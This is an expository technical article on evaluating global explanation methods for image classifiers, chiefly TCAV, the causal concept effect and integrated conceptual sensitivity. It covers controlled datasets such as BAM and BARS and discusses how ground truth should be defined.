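# Testing global explanations of image classifiers on controlled and narrow image sets

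## Global explanations and the reasons for testing them on controlled images

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It learns to sort pictures through training, which adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of example images. People cannot tell from these weights which properties of the pictures the network relies on. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to identify those properties.

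Most XAI methods for images produce local explanations, which account for one prediction on one image. A local explanation is usually a heatmap (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its estimated importance. A global explanation states what the classifier relies on across a whole class or dataset, for instance that it uses stripes to recognise zebras. Global explanations are hard to derive from local ones. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat pictures, one of which has brighter ears in its heatmap. To learn how much ears matter for "cat" in general, someone would have to inspect each picture's heatmap and judge by eye. Heatmaps also show where the network responded but not what it responded to, as *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out. For example, a bright patch on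 a red triangle could mean that the network responded to the colour or to the corners.

### Kinds of global explanation

Some global methods score a concept that the user names in advance. A concept here is a property of images that people have a word for, such as "striped" or "beak". For example, the user supplies pictures of stripes and gets a number for how strongly stripes influence the classifier's prediction of "zebra".

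Other methods find concepts automatically, so the user doesn't have to guess them beforehand. They work on activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for an image. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, trace how these methods developed from one another. ACE cuts images into segments at several scales and clusters the segments with similar activations, so one cluster may hold car tyres and another headlights. ConceptSHAP searches for a set of concepts complete enough to account for the network's predictions, and divides the credit among them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. ICE replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorization, which writes each activation as a sum of parts, and CRAFT applies that factorization repeatedly to break concepts into sub-concepts. With all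 of these methods, someone still has to look at the image patches grouped under a concept and decide what they show.

Another approach uses a generative model to edit one attribute of an image, say by adding glasses to a face, and records any change in the classifier's output. If the output changes, the edited image is a counterfactual. An attribute whose edits change the output on many images is a candidate for a global explanation. Editing can also support methods that score named concepts. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model generates example images of a concept from a text prompt and another removes the concept from images of a class. It then examines whether explanations learned from generated images agree with those learned from real ones.

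Finally, an explanation can be a rule in words, such as "the image has a beak or a crest, and it has wings". *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests one such method, FLUENT, on synthetic images built from 16 concepts. Each concept is a distinct visual pattern that appears at a random position and size on a tiled background, and each rule includes 8 of the 16 concepts. Because the labels, concepts and rules are known, the test can score the predicted label, the detected concepts and the selected rule separately. On photographs, it would be hard to tell a wrong rule from a missed concept.

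### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

The best-known method for named concepts is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), introduced by Kim and colleagues. The activations of layer $l$ on image $x$, written $f_l(x)$, are a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in $m$-dimensional space. The user assembles a probe dataset of positive images, which show the concept $C$, and negative images, which are normally selected at random. Kim and colleagues managed with as few as 30 concept images from a search engine. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the positive images from those of the negative ones. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is the unit vector perpendicular to this surface that points to the concept's side. These classifiers rarely separate the two sets perfectly, and Nicolson and colleagues put their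 typical accuracy at 80 to 95%.

The next step measures what the concept does to a class. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the remainder of the network, which turns the activations of layer $l$ into the output for class $k$. The sensitivity of that output to the concept, on one image, is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l .$$

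If it is positive, a small push of the activations towards the concept raises the class output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this holds:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{N_k^{+}}{N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of images with label $k$ and $N_k^{+}$ is the number of those images on which the directional derivative is positive.

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive directional derivative along the CAV for "striped", the score is 80/100 = 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so 80 tiny positive derivatives and 20 large negative ones would also give 0.8. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

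Whether 0.8 is high depends on what meaningless vectors score. Two random sets of images also yield a CAV with a score, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives 0.5 as the expected score for a random direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. With that many runs, the test is easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean is about 0.0045, and a mean of 0.52 would be highly significant.

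Comparing the concept's scores with those of actual random vectors, as Nicolson and colleagues describe, is a stricter check than comparing them with 0.5, which is only an average. A score of 0.8 stands out if the random vectors all score between 0.45 and 0.55, but not if they range from 0.1 to 0.9. Such wide ranges are to be expected in some layers. In the last layer before the output, $h_{l,k}$ is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image and any vector scores either 0 or 1.

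As the number of random images $n$ grows, the variance of the CAV shrinks like $1/n$, but *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that the variance of the TCAV score need not shrink with it. A likely reason is that the score counts the signs of derivatives. When many derivatives are close to zero, a small change in the CAV's direction can flip the signs of a large share of them at once.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used networks and found, among other things, that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. These findings agree with common sense about the objects, but this is only mildly reassuring about the explanation of the network. A method that returned sensible-looking concepts whatever the network did would also agree with common sense.

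### Controlled, narrow and clean

An explanation's plausibility is not a reliable sign that it is correct. When an explanation looks odd, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly described a network that behaves oddly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Unifying VXAI* that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart by looking. A plausible explanation may also be wrong, since a faulty method can produce one for a faulty network.

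Ordinary photographs offer little help in separating the two, because nobody can photograph the same zebra without its stripes while keeping the grass, light and pose unchanged. Researchers therefore use image sets that are simpler in some way, but discussions of these sets tend to confuse three properties. A dataset is controlled if its makers can set the factors of each image, such as colour or shape, one by one. It is narrow if it shows one kind of subject with few sources of variation. It is clean if it has no spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label without being part of its meaning.

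| Dataset | Controlled | Narrow | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: computer-rendered scenes of simple 3D shapes | Yes | Yes | If the makers vary the factors independently |
| CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces with labels for attributes such as hair colour | No | Yes | No, since some attributes tend to occur together |
| ImageNet: photographs of a great many kinds of object | No | No | No, since objects come with their usual surroundings |

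A controlled image set can still contain spurious cues, sometimes by design. Decoy MNIST, one of the sets that Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) review in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, consists of handwritten digits with a grey patch in the corner. Its makers deliberately tied the shade of the patch to the digit in the training images and made it random in the test images. Spurious cues can also get in unnoticed. The FLUENT test fixes every concept and every rule, but *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* concedes that the test does not rule out that the network used shortcuts in the background.

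Narrowness is the property of an image set that most easily makes a method look better than it is. If all the faces in a set look straight at the camera, the eyes are always in the same place, and a concept vector for "eyes" may work for reasons that would not carry over to ImageNet.

### Colour and shape

Much depends on how the factors are combined, and a small example shows why. The task is to tell triangles from other shapes, and every shape is either red or blue.

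In a balanced set, half of the triangles and half of the other shapes are red. Colour then carries no information about the label, and a classifier that uses only colour is right half of the time. If 95% of the triangles and 5% of the other shapes are red, the rule "red means triangle" is right for 95% of the triangles and 95% of the other shapes, so its accuracy is 95% whatever the proportion of triangles. If all triangles are red and nothing else is, colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, and we cannot tell from accuracy on such images which one a network uses.

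A network can also use both shape and color. Let $s$ be +1 for a triangle and −1 for any other shape, let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the network answer "triangle" whenever $2s+c$ is above zero. A red triangle scores 3, a blue triangle 1, a red square −1 and a blue square −3.

| Network | Balanced set | 95% / 5% set | Colour and shape always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
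| Colour only | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Both, with score $2s+c$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third network makes no errors, even on the balanced set. Yet recolouring a shape changes the network's score by 2, and changing the shape changes it by 4. An explanation that gave colour no weight would describe the task correctly but not this network. A balanced test set can expose a network that relies on colour alone, but perfect accuracy on it does not prove that the network ignores colour.

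Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran a similar experiment with backgrounds in place of colour. XAI-Units is an open-source benchmark for feature attribution methods, which assign an importance to each input and include heatmaps. Its image generator lays geometric shapes or pictures of dinosaurs over textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often with every background, and in the imbalanced version, some pairings are more frequent. Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 images of each kind and trained two types of network from five random starting points: a convolutional network, which builds up local features, and a vision transformer, which relates patches from all over the image. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on the shape.

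The convolutional network's share on the shape fell from about 95% on balanced images to between 50 and 53% on imbalanced ones, while its test accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. The transformer's share fell from around 70% to between 49 and 58%, while its accuracy rose from 82% to 96%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit the background. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Accuracy varied between runs by around ten percentage points, so the convolutional network's gain is within the noise. The shift towards the background was also measured with the same methods that the benchmark is meant to test. Swapping the backgrounds and recording the change in the output would have settled the question without relying on those methods.

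### What counts as the right answer

Scoring an explanation requires a ground truth, an independent answer to compare it with. Researchers use the rule that generated the labels, the measured effect of changing a factor, or human annotation. These can give different answers for the same network, and each can be wrong for different reasons.

The labelling rule takes the least work to use. Whoever made the triangles knows that shape decides the label, and marks down any explanation that mentions colour. This works only if the network learned the rule. DFKI, the German research centre that maintains the VXAI framework of Dembinsky and colleagues, calls this the central assumption behind comparisons with a dataset's ground truth. Such comparisons take accurate predictions as evidence that the network has learned the intended reasons. The network with the score $2s+c$ is a counterexample to that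 assumption.

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem for tabular data, though not for their images, by writing the network's weights by hand so that it computes the intended rule exactly. One of the attribution methods they tested is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. When the importance of one feature depended on the value of another, the method's error was 0.000 on the hand-built network and 0.084 on a trained one. Some of that extra error may well arise because the trained network had not quite learned the rule. Because they knew the exact answer, Lee and colleagues also found that Captum, a software library for attribution methods, normalised the scores of another method, DeepLIFT, in the wrong place. DeepLIFT's error on irrelevant features was 62.9 with Captum's default settings and zero after the correction.

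But a hand-built network has quirks that a trained one may lack. On data where one feature cancels another, Integrated Gradients did worse on the hand-built network (0.175) than on the trained one (0.060), because the hand-set weights pushed the gradients to zero. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's success on such networks does not guarantee success on real ones.

A measured effect avoids the assumption altogether. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the features responsible for the label from the features that influence the model's prediction, and argue that an explanation should answer for the latter, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. They define the importance of a part $S_j$ of an image $x$ as

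$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

the output on the whole image minus the output after the part has gone. This is well defined for a mediocre network as much as for a perfect one. It is also local. Averaging such differences over many images gives a global quantity, as the causal concept effect (CaCE) does for the addition or removal of a concept.

The answer then depends on what "gone" means. In the colour example, turning a red triangle blue moves the score by 2, while turning it grey, if grey counts as $c=0$, moves it by 1. Neither figure is the true importance of red, because each measures the effect of a different change. Redundant features are also a problem. If a network can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wings, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero.

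Removing a part from a photograph also leaves a hole. Kumar and Ahuja list how concept methods have handled this: ACE paints the region grey, MCD fills it with invented content, and CRAFT leaves the pixels alone and sets the concept to zero among the activations. Any of these can give the network an input unlike anything in its training data, and its output may then mean little. Controlled images can avoid this problem. In FunnyBirds, a set of rendered birds, the software shows the background behind a missing wing, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the network was trained on.

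For real photographs, the remaining option is to compare explanations with human annotations. People outline the region they consider relevant or list the concepts that belong to a class, and an explanation scores higher when it agrees with their judgement. This doesn't help in the colour example, because an outline around the triangle is equally consistent with a network that uses colour and one that uses shape.

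Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much such scores can vary even when the explanation method stays the same. They trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned one variant so that its heatmaps would fall inside the regions radiologists had marked and another so that they would fall outside. For atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, the original network and the two variants performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83 (AUC is a measure of classification accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet heatmaps produced with the same method, Grad-CAM, hit the marked region at rates of 0.11 for the original network, 0.58 for the first variant and 0.03 for the second. The hit rate therefore depends on the network and does not measure the quality of Grad-CAM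 alone. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning changed which parts of the image the networks use or only their heatmaps, and the radiologists' markings cannot settle this.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Dembinsky and colleagues identified 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations, condensed their measures into 41 groups, and found no standard protocol or consensus on which measures to use. Kumar and Ahuja report the same for methods that discover concepts. Each new method came with its own new measure of faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the network computes. They add a simple check on such measures, which should give an explanation a worse score as random concepts replace the real ones. The earlier measures they compared with their own failed this check.

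The most complete survey of tests with a built-in answer is the review by Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart. It covers sixteen ways of constructing such an answer for images, which were used to test 32 explanation methods in total. These tests are meant to settle disagreements among explanation methods, but different studies found different methods to be best. The review attributes this to differences in the network, the task and the images, and notes that most of the sixteen studies took little account of the earlier ones. Eleven of the tests are also tied to their own images. Other researchers can apply the remaining five to images of their choice, and all five build mosaics, in which the right answer is a tile of the grid.

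Two measures can disagree about which explanation method is best even when both use the same correct answer. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti reduced the FunnyBirds images to black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes, measured each part's importance by removing it, and compared heatmaps from six methods with those measurements. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.38, and LIME scored lowest, at 0.29. On a measure of how well a heatmap separates important from unimportant pixels, LIME scored highest, at 0.93, while the plain gradient scored 0.50, no better than a random map. LIME scored well on the second measure because it first cut the image into segments, which kept its heatmap off the empty background, but it still assigned importance to the wrong parts of the bird.

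Nearly all of this work concerns local explanations. The sixteen image tests used explanation methods 126 times, and only one of those uses was of TCAV, a global method. Part of the reason is that few datasets have the labels needed to check global explanations based on concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets carry concept labels. They build synthetic datasets for concept bottleneck models, which detect concepts first and then predict the class from them, and let the user choose the concepts and the quality of the annotation. Researchers have not always used the labels that do exist. The CUB collection of bird photographs has concept labels, but *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the experiments it examined had reported global concept weights without comparing them with those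 labels.

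## Pasted objects and coloured bars with a known cause

The earliest controlled tests of TCAV added something to ordinary photographs, such as a written word or a cut-out dog. Later ones used drawings of a single coloured bar. In both, the researchers decided how often the added feature appeared with each label and could remove or change it to see whether a network depended on it. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote the three main studies that followed, which include some of the least favourable early results for TCAV.

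### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", with probability $p$, and trained four networks, each with a different $p$. When $p=0$, every cab has the word "cab" at the bottom, so the photograph and the caption both predict the label perfectly, and a network can use either or both.

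The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it used the photograph or the caption. They took steady high accuracy as a sign that it relied on the photograph, and a fall in accuracy as a sign that it relied on the caption. They then trained one CAV on photographs of the class and another on captions, with all the other pixels shuffled, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

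On cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions and had high TCAV scores for the photograph. On cucumbers, the networks trained on noisier captions had higher accuracy without captions and higher TCAV scores for the photograph. Kim and colleagues call this a close match, but the two measures can match only in direction. A TCAV score counts positive derivatives and accuracy counts right answers, so their values need not be equal.

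The paper also calls its ground truth approximate, and it is rougher than it looks because, as with colour and shape earlier, a network that is accurate without the caption may still use it when there is one. Suppose a network adds 2 points for a cab-like picture and 3 points for the word "cab", and answers "cab" whenever the total is above 1. It would label every uncaptioned cab correctly, even though the caption adds more points than the picture. A more direct test would have been to write "cucumber" on a picture of a cab and record the answer.

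Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test heatmaps with 50 people recruited online. For each class and each of two heatmap methods, a participant saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This result counts against heatmaps, but it isn't a fair comparison with TCAV, because participants had to judge importance from a heatmap by eye, while Kim and colleagues read the TCAV scores directly as numbers.

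### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used pasted objects instead of captions. Their benchmark, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, including dogs, birds and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, bowling alleys and bamboo forests. They discarded scene photographs that already contained any of the ten objects, then cut objects out of other photographs and pasted them at random positions into the remaining scenes. Each kind of object appears in 1,000 images of each kind of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. Every image has an object label and a scene label.

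One network was trained to name the object and a second to name the scene. Removing the object or the scene showed that the two networks relied on different parts of the image. The object network scored 91.1% on the full images and 93.1% when grey replaced the scene. The scene network scored 94.0% on the full images and 95.5% without the objects. Each network scored just under 10%, about chance for ten classes, when given only the part it was not trained to name.

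An explanation method should therefore rate objects as more important for the object network than for the scene network. The model contrast score measures whether it does:

$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_c(f_1)-G_c(f_2),$$

where $G_c(f)$ is the importance, between 0 and 1, that the method gives to concept $c$ in network $f$, and $f_1$ is the network that relies on the concept more. For a heatmap, $G_c$ is the average brightness inside the object's outline, taken over correctly classified images. For TCAV it is the TCAV score.

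The benchmark gives a ranking but no absolute values, because the removal test doesn't establish what value an object should get. Even in the scene network, the right value for objects may not be zero, since the network did slightly better without them. Yang and Kim add that requiring low values would favour a useless method that rates everything as unimportant, and that two methods may use different scales. Taking the difference between two networks deals with the useless method, whose contrast is zero. It deals less well with different scales, because a method whose values cluster near 0 and 1 can get a larger contrast than one with moderate values, even if both rank the networks correctly.

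TCAV had the highest contrast of all the methods, closely followed by the heatmap method Grad-CAM.

Yang and Kim also tried to set importance in finer steps. They trained ten scene networks, with a dog in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest was always among the classes with a dog, so the dog became a weaker clue to bamboo forest as more classes contained it, and no clue when all ten did. They measured the clue's strength by how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog. TCAV's contrast scores had the highest correlation with these falls, again just ahead of Grad-CAM.

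The drops in accuracy form two groups, although the design suggests a finer gradation. With dogs in one to six of the classes, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no consistent trend as the number of classes rose. With dogs in seven or more, it changed by at most 2 points. A method could therefore get a high correlation by separating the two groups, without ranking the networks within them.

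BAM has two other measures, which apply to single images and so can't test TCAV. The input dependence rate is the share of images in which a heatmap gives a pasted object less importance than the patch of scenery it covers. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-like patch until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. The rate is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the importance of the region it covers by less than 10%. Most of the heatmap methods failed this test on more than 80% of the images. The plain gradient did well on both measures but poorly on the model contrast score, so the best method depends on the measure.

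Yang and Kim say that BAM results are not guaranteed to carry over to natural images, but that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail a harder one. BAM is therefore a way to reject methods, and TCAV's first place means only that BAM gave no reason to reject it.

### The causal concept effect

In BAM, every object appears equally often with every scene. Ordinary image sets lack this balance. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) argue that TCAV goes wrong when concepts occur together. Their example is a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles are strongly correlated. A good classifier may recognise bicycles without using the cars, so erasing the cars would not change its output for "bicycle". An explanation based on correlation would still list cars as a reason.

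The causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=0)],$$

where $I$ is an image, $g$ is the process that turns a list of concepts into an image, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over the images it produces. The notation $do(C=1)$ comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. It means that someone puts the concept into every image, whatever else the image contains, and $do(C=0)$ means that someone takes it out. The more familiar $\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=1]$ averages over the images that happen to contain the concept, along with everything that tends to come with it. Goyal and colleagues use the version without the intervention as a baseline, under the name ConExp:

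$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=0].$$

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on $g$. Pasting the same car into every street is a different process from the one that puts cars into real streets, and the two can give different effects for the same classifier.

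### Red and green bars

Each BARS image shows one horizontal or vertical bar in red or green. The orientation is the label and the colour is the concept. A program draws the bars, so it can redraw each one in the other colour with the same position and width. This allows an exact calculation of the true CaCE, which is the average difference in the classifier's output between the two versions.

Suppose there are 100 horizontal bars, 90 red and 10 green, and 100 vertical bars, 10 red and 90 green. A network that outputs 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones, whatever their colour, averages 0.9 on the red bars and 0.1 on the green ones, so ConExp is 0.8. But recolouring a bar never changes this network's output, so CaCE is 0.

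Goyal and colleagues trained a network on images with this 90/10 split and found that, given enough training data, it learned to ignore colour. The CaCE for colour was zero, yet the TCAV score was 1.0. They think the correlation probably distorted the TCAV score. This could happen, for example, if most of the red examples in the probe dataset are horizontal. The linear classifier can then separate red from green partly by orientation, so the vector for "red" also points towards "horizontal". Nicolson and colleagues later found mixed vectors of this kind with images where only triangles were red.

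Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with other splits. The table's "ConExp from proportions" column gives values calculated as in the example above, for a network that always answers correctly on a set with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True CaCE | ConExp from proportions | ConExp as measured | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
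| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The measured ConExp is close to the value expected from the proportions alone, whether or not the network relies on colour, so it mostly reflects the dataset. The true effect is zero for the 90/10 split and 0.47 for the 98/2 split, so it is not proportional to the bias in the images and could not have been predicted from the percentages.

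TCAV fails here partly because of its scale. Its neutral value is 0.5, not 0, so a score of 0.76 does not mean an effect of 76%, and comparing it with a CaCE of 0.00 is somewhat unfair. The TCAV score is lowest where the effect is zero and highest where the effect is largest, which fits its good result on BAM, where only the order matters. But ConExp also puts the four splits in the right order, and it measures little about the network beyond whether its answers are correct. The order is easy to get right when the bias in the images and the network's reliance on it rise together.

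### Estimating the effect without redrawing the image

No program can redraw a photograph with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues approximated this with a generative model called a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder network that rebuilds an image from $z$. Their version also gives both networks the class label and the concept label, so the decoder can generate an image with or without the concept.

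Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE are two ways to estimate the effect. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. From a random $z$, it builds one image with the concept and one without, then averages the difference in the classifier's output over many such pairs. EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder finds its $z$, the decoder rebuilds the image with the concept flipped, and the estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the real and rebuilt images. EncDec-CaCE also works for a chosen set of images, such as the classifier's mistakes.

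To test how well this works on photographs, they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and position, and trained a network to tell the two rooms apart. They could measure the object's true effect by leaving it out. They also trained networks to classify CelebA faces as male or female, with blonde hair as the concept. They couldn't measure the true effect of hair colour, so they used StarGAN, a separate image generator that changes hair colour realistically, as the reference.

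| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bathrooms / showers | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Bathrooms / showers | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Women / men | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Women / men | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

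Dec-CaCE comes close to the true effect on the bars and the rooms, while EncDec-CaCE often estimates half of it or less. This may be because Dec-CaCE compares two generated images, so decoder flaws such as blur appear in both, whereas EncDec-CaCE compares a generated image with a real one. On faces, EncDec-CaCE is closer to the reference and agrees with it almost perfectly. But Goyal and colleagues also calculated that reference by comparing a real face with an edited one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

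The same bias, a 60/40 split, had no effect on the bars but an effect of 0.13 on the rooms. Goyal and colleagues had picked bathrooms and showers because they are the two scene classes easiest to confuse. When they used classes that were easy to tell apart, the networks did not use the object and the effect was zero. Networks seem to rely on a spurious clue when the intended one is difficult to use.

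The fourth dataset was Colored MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a typical colour, with more or less variation around it. As the colours became more variable, the true effect of colour on the classifier fell from 0.094 to 0.058. Dec-CaCE's estimates were always within 0.003 of the true effect, while TCAV and ConExp overestimated it by more than half. Larger classifiers depended more on colour than smaller ones.

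A VAE learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so it may add a bicycle whenever it adds a car. Goyal and colleagues admit that no statistical test can rule this out, but they propose two checks that can expose a bad estimate. The estimated effect should be large for the label itself and close to zero for a random marker unrelated to anything. On Colored MNIST, the label's effect was 0.152 and the random marker's was 0.003. The maximum is 0.2, because changing the answer completely from one digit to another changes two of the ten outputs by 1, and the score averages over all ten.

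More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, but some of them measure a different effect. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) first finds the noise from which the diffusion model would generate the given image. It then changes one attribute, updates every attribute that depends on it according to a causal graph, and generates the new image from the same noise. If age affects hair colour in the graph, making a face older also turns its hair grey, and the change in a classifier's output includes the effect of the hair. Estimating CaCE would require keeping the hair as it was. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model, so users can switch a concept on or off while the model preserves the correlations between features. This makes the pictures more believable,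 but it is a drawback for estimating CaCE, because changing correlated features together reintroduces the confounding.

### Signs and sizes

TCAV can go wrong even on balanced images, although Goyal and colleagues blamed its errors on correlation. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify bars by orientation, using images where colour and orientation were independent. The network was right on every test image, and changing a bar's colour changed its output by only 0.0011 on average. Colour was still significant under TCAV's own test in two of the network's three layers. This conflicts with Goyal and colleagues' report that TCAV gave colour no importance on balanced bars.

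The network retained information about colour that it did not need. A linear classifier could tell red from green perfectly from the activations of any of the three layers. A second network, trained to name the colour, retained little information about orientation, and linear classifiers for orientation did little better than chance. A good CAV therefore shows only that a layer contains information about a concept, and directional derivatives are needed to show whether the network uses it.

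TCAV keeps only the signs of these derivatives. The earlier network scores shape and colour as $2s+c$. If the weight of colour shrinks so that the score becomes $2s+0.001c$, recolouring a shape changes the network's score by only 0.002. But moving towards red still raises the network's score on every image, so the TCAV score for red is 1.0, the same as for the shape.

Schrouff and colleagues replace the sign with a size. Let $a$ be the activations for an image and $a'$ those of a baseline, such as a black image, that stands for missing information. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

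$$\mathrm{ICS}=\big((a-a')\cdot v_C\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\,d\alpha .$$

The factor in front of the integral is the distance between the baseline and the image along the concept direction. The integral is the average sensitivity to the concept along the straight path between them. This is Integrated Gradients applied to a concept vector instead of pixels. The global score is the average of ICS over many images.

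One choice of baseline makes the formula much simpler. If $a'=a-\lambda v_C$, the path runs exactly along the concept vector, and the integral adds up to

$$\mathrm{ICS}=h_k(a)-h_k(a-\lambda v_C),$$

the output for the image minus the output after subtracting some of the concept from its activations. This looks like CaCE, but Schrouff and colleagues point out that it isn't a causal effect, because there may be no image with those activations. They also found that they could flip the CAV's verdict on an image with changes that were invisible to the eye, while the network's prediction stayed the same.

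They used the model contrast score to compare the two scores on BARS and BAM. For the sign-based score, the ideal contrast is 0.5, since a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, a larger contrast is better. They recalculated each contrast many times with CAVs trained on resampled images. On BARS, the median contrast of the sign-based score in the three layers was 0.00, 0.00 and 1.00 for orientation, and 0.93, 0.00 and 1.00 for colour. In five of these six cases, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. With a black image as the baseline, the medians for ICS were between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval went below 0.27.

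The results for the last layer of a ResNet50 network on BAM were similar:

| Concept | Sign-based score, median (95% interval) | ICS, concept subtracted | ICS, black image | ICS, neutral prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
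| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The score for an irrelevant concept tended to jump between 0 and 1 from one CAV to the next instead of staying near 0.5. Averaging over many CAVs helps if the jumps cancel out, but not if a tiny effect has the same sign every time. These results also change the meaning of TCAV's first place in Yang and Kim's ranking. A larger contrast always ranked higher there, but when a score's neutral value is 0.5, a contrast of 1 is as wrong as a contrast of 0.

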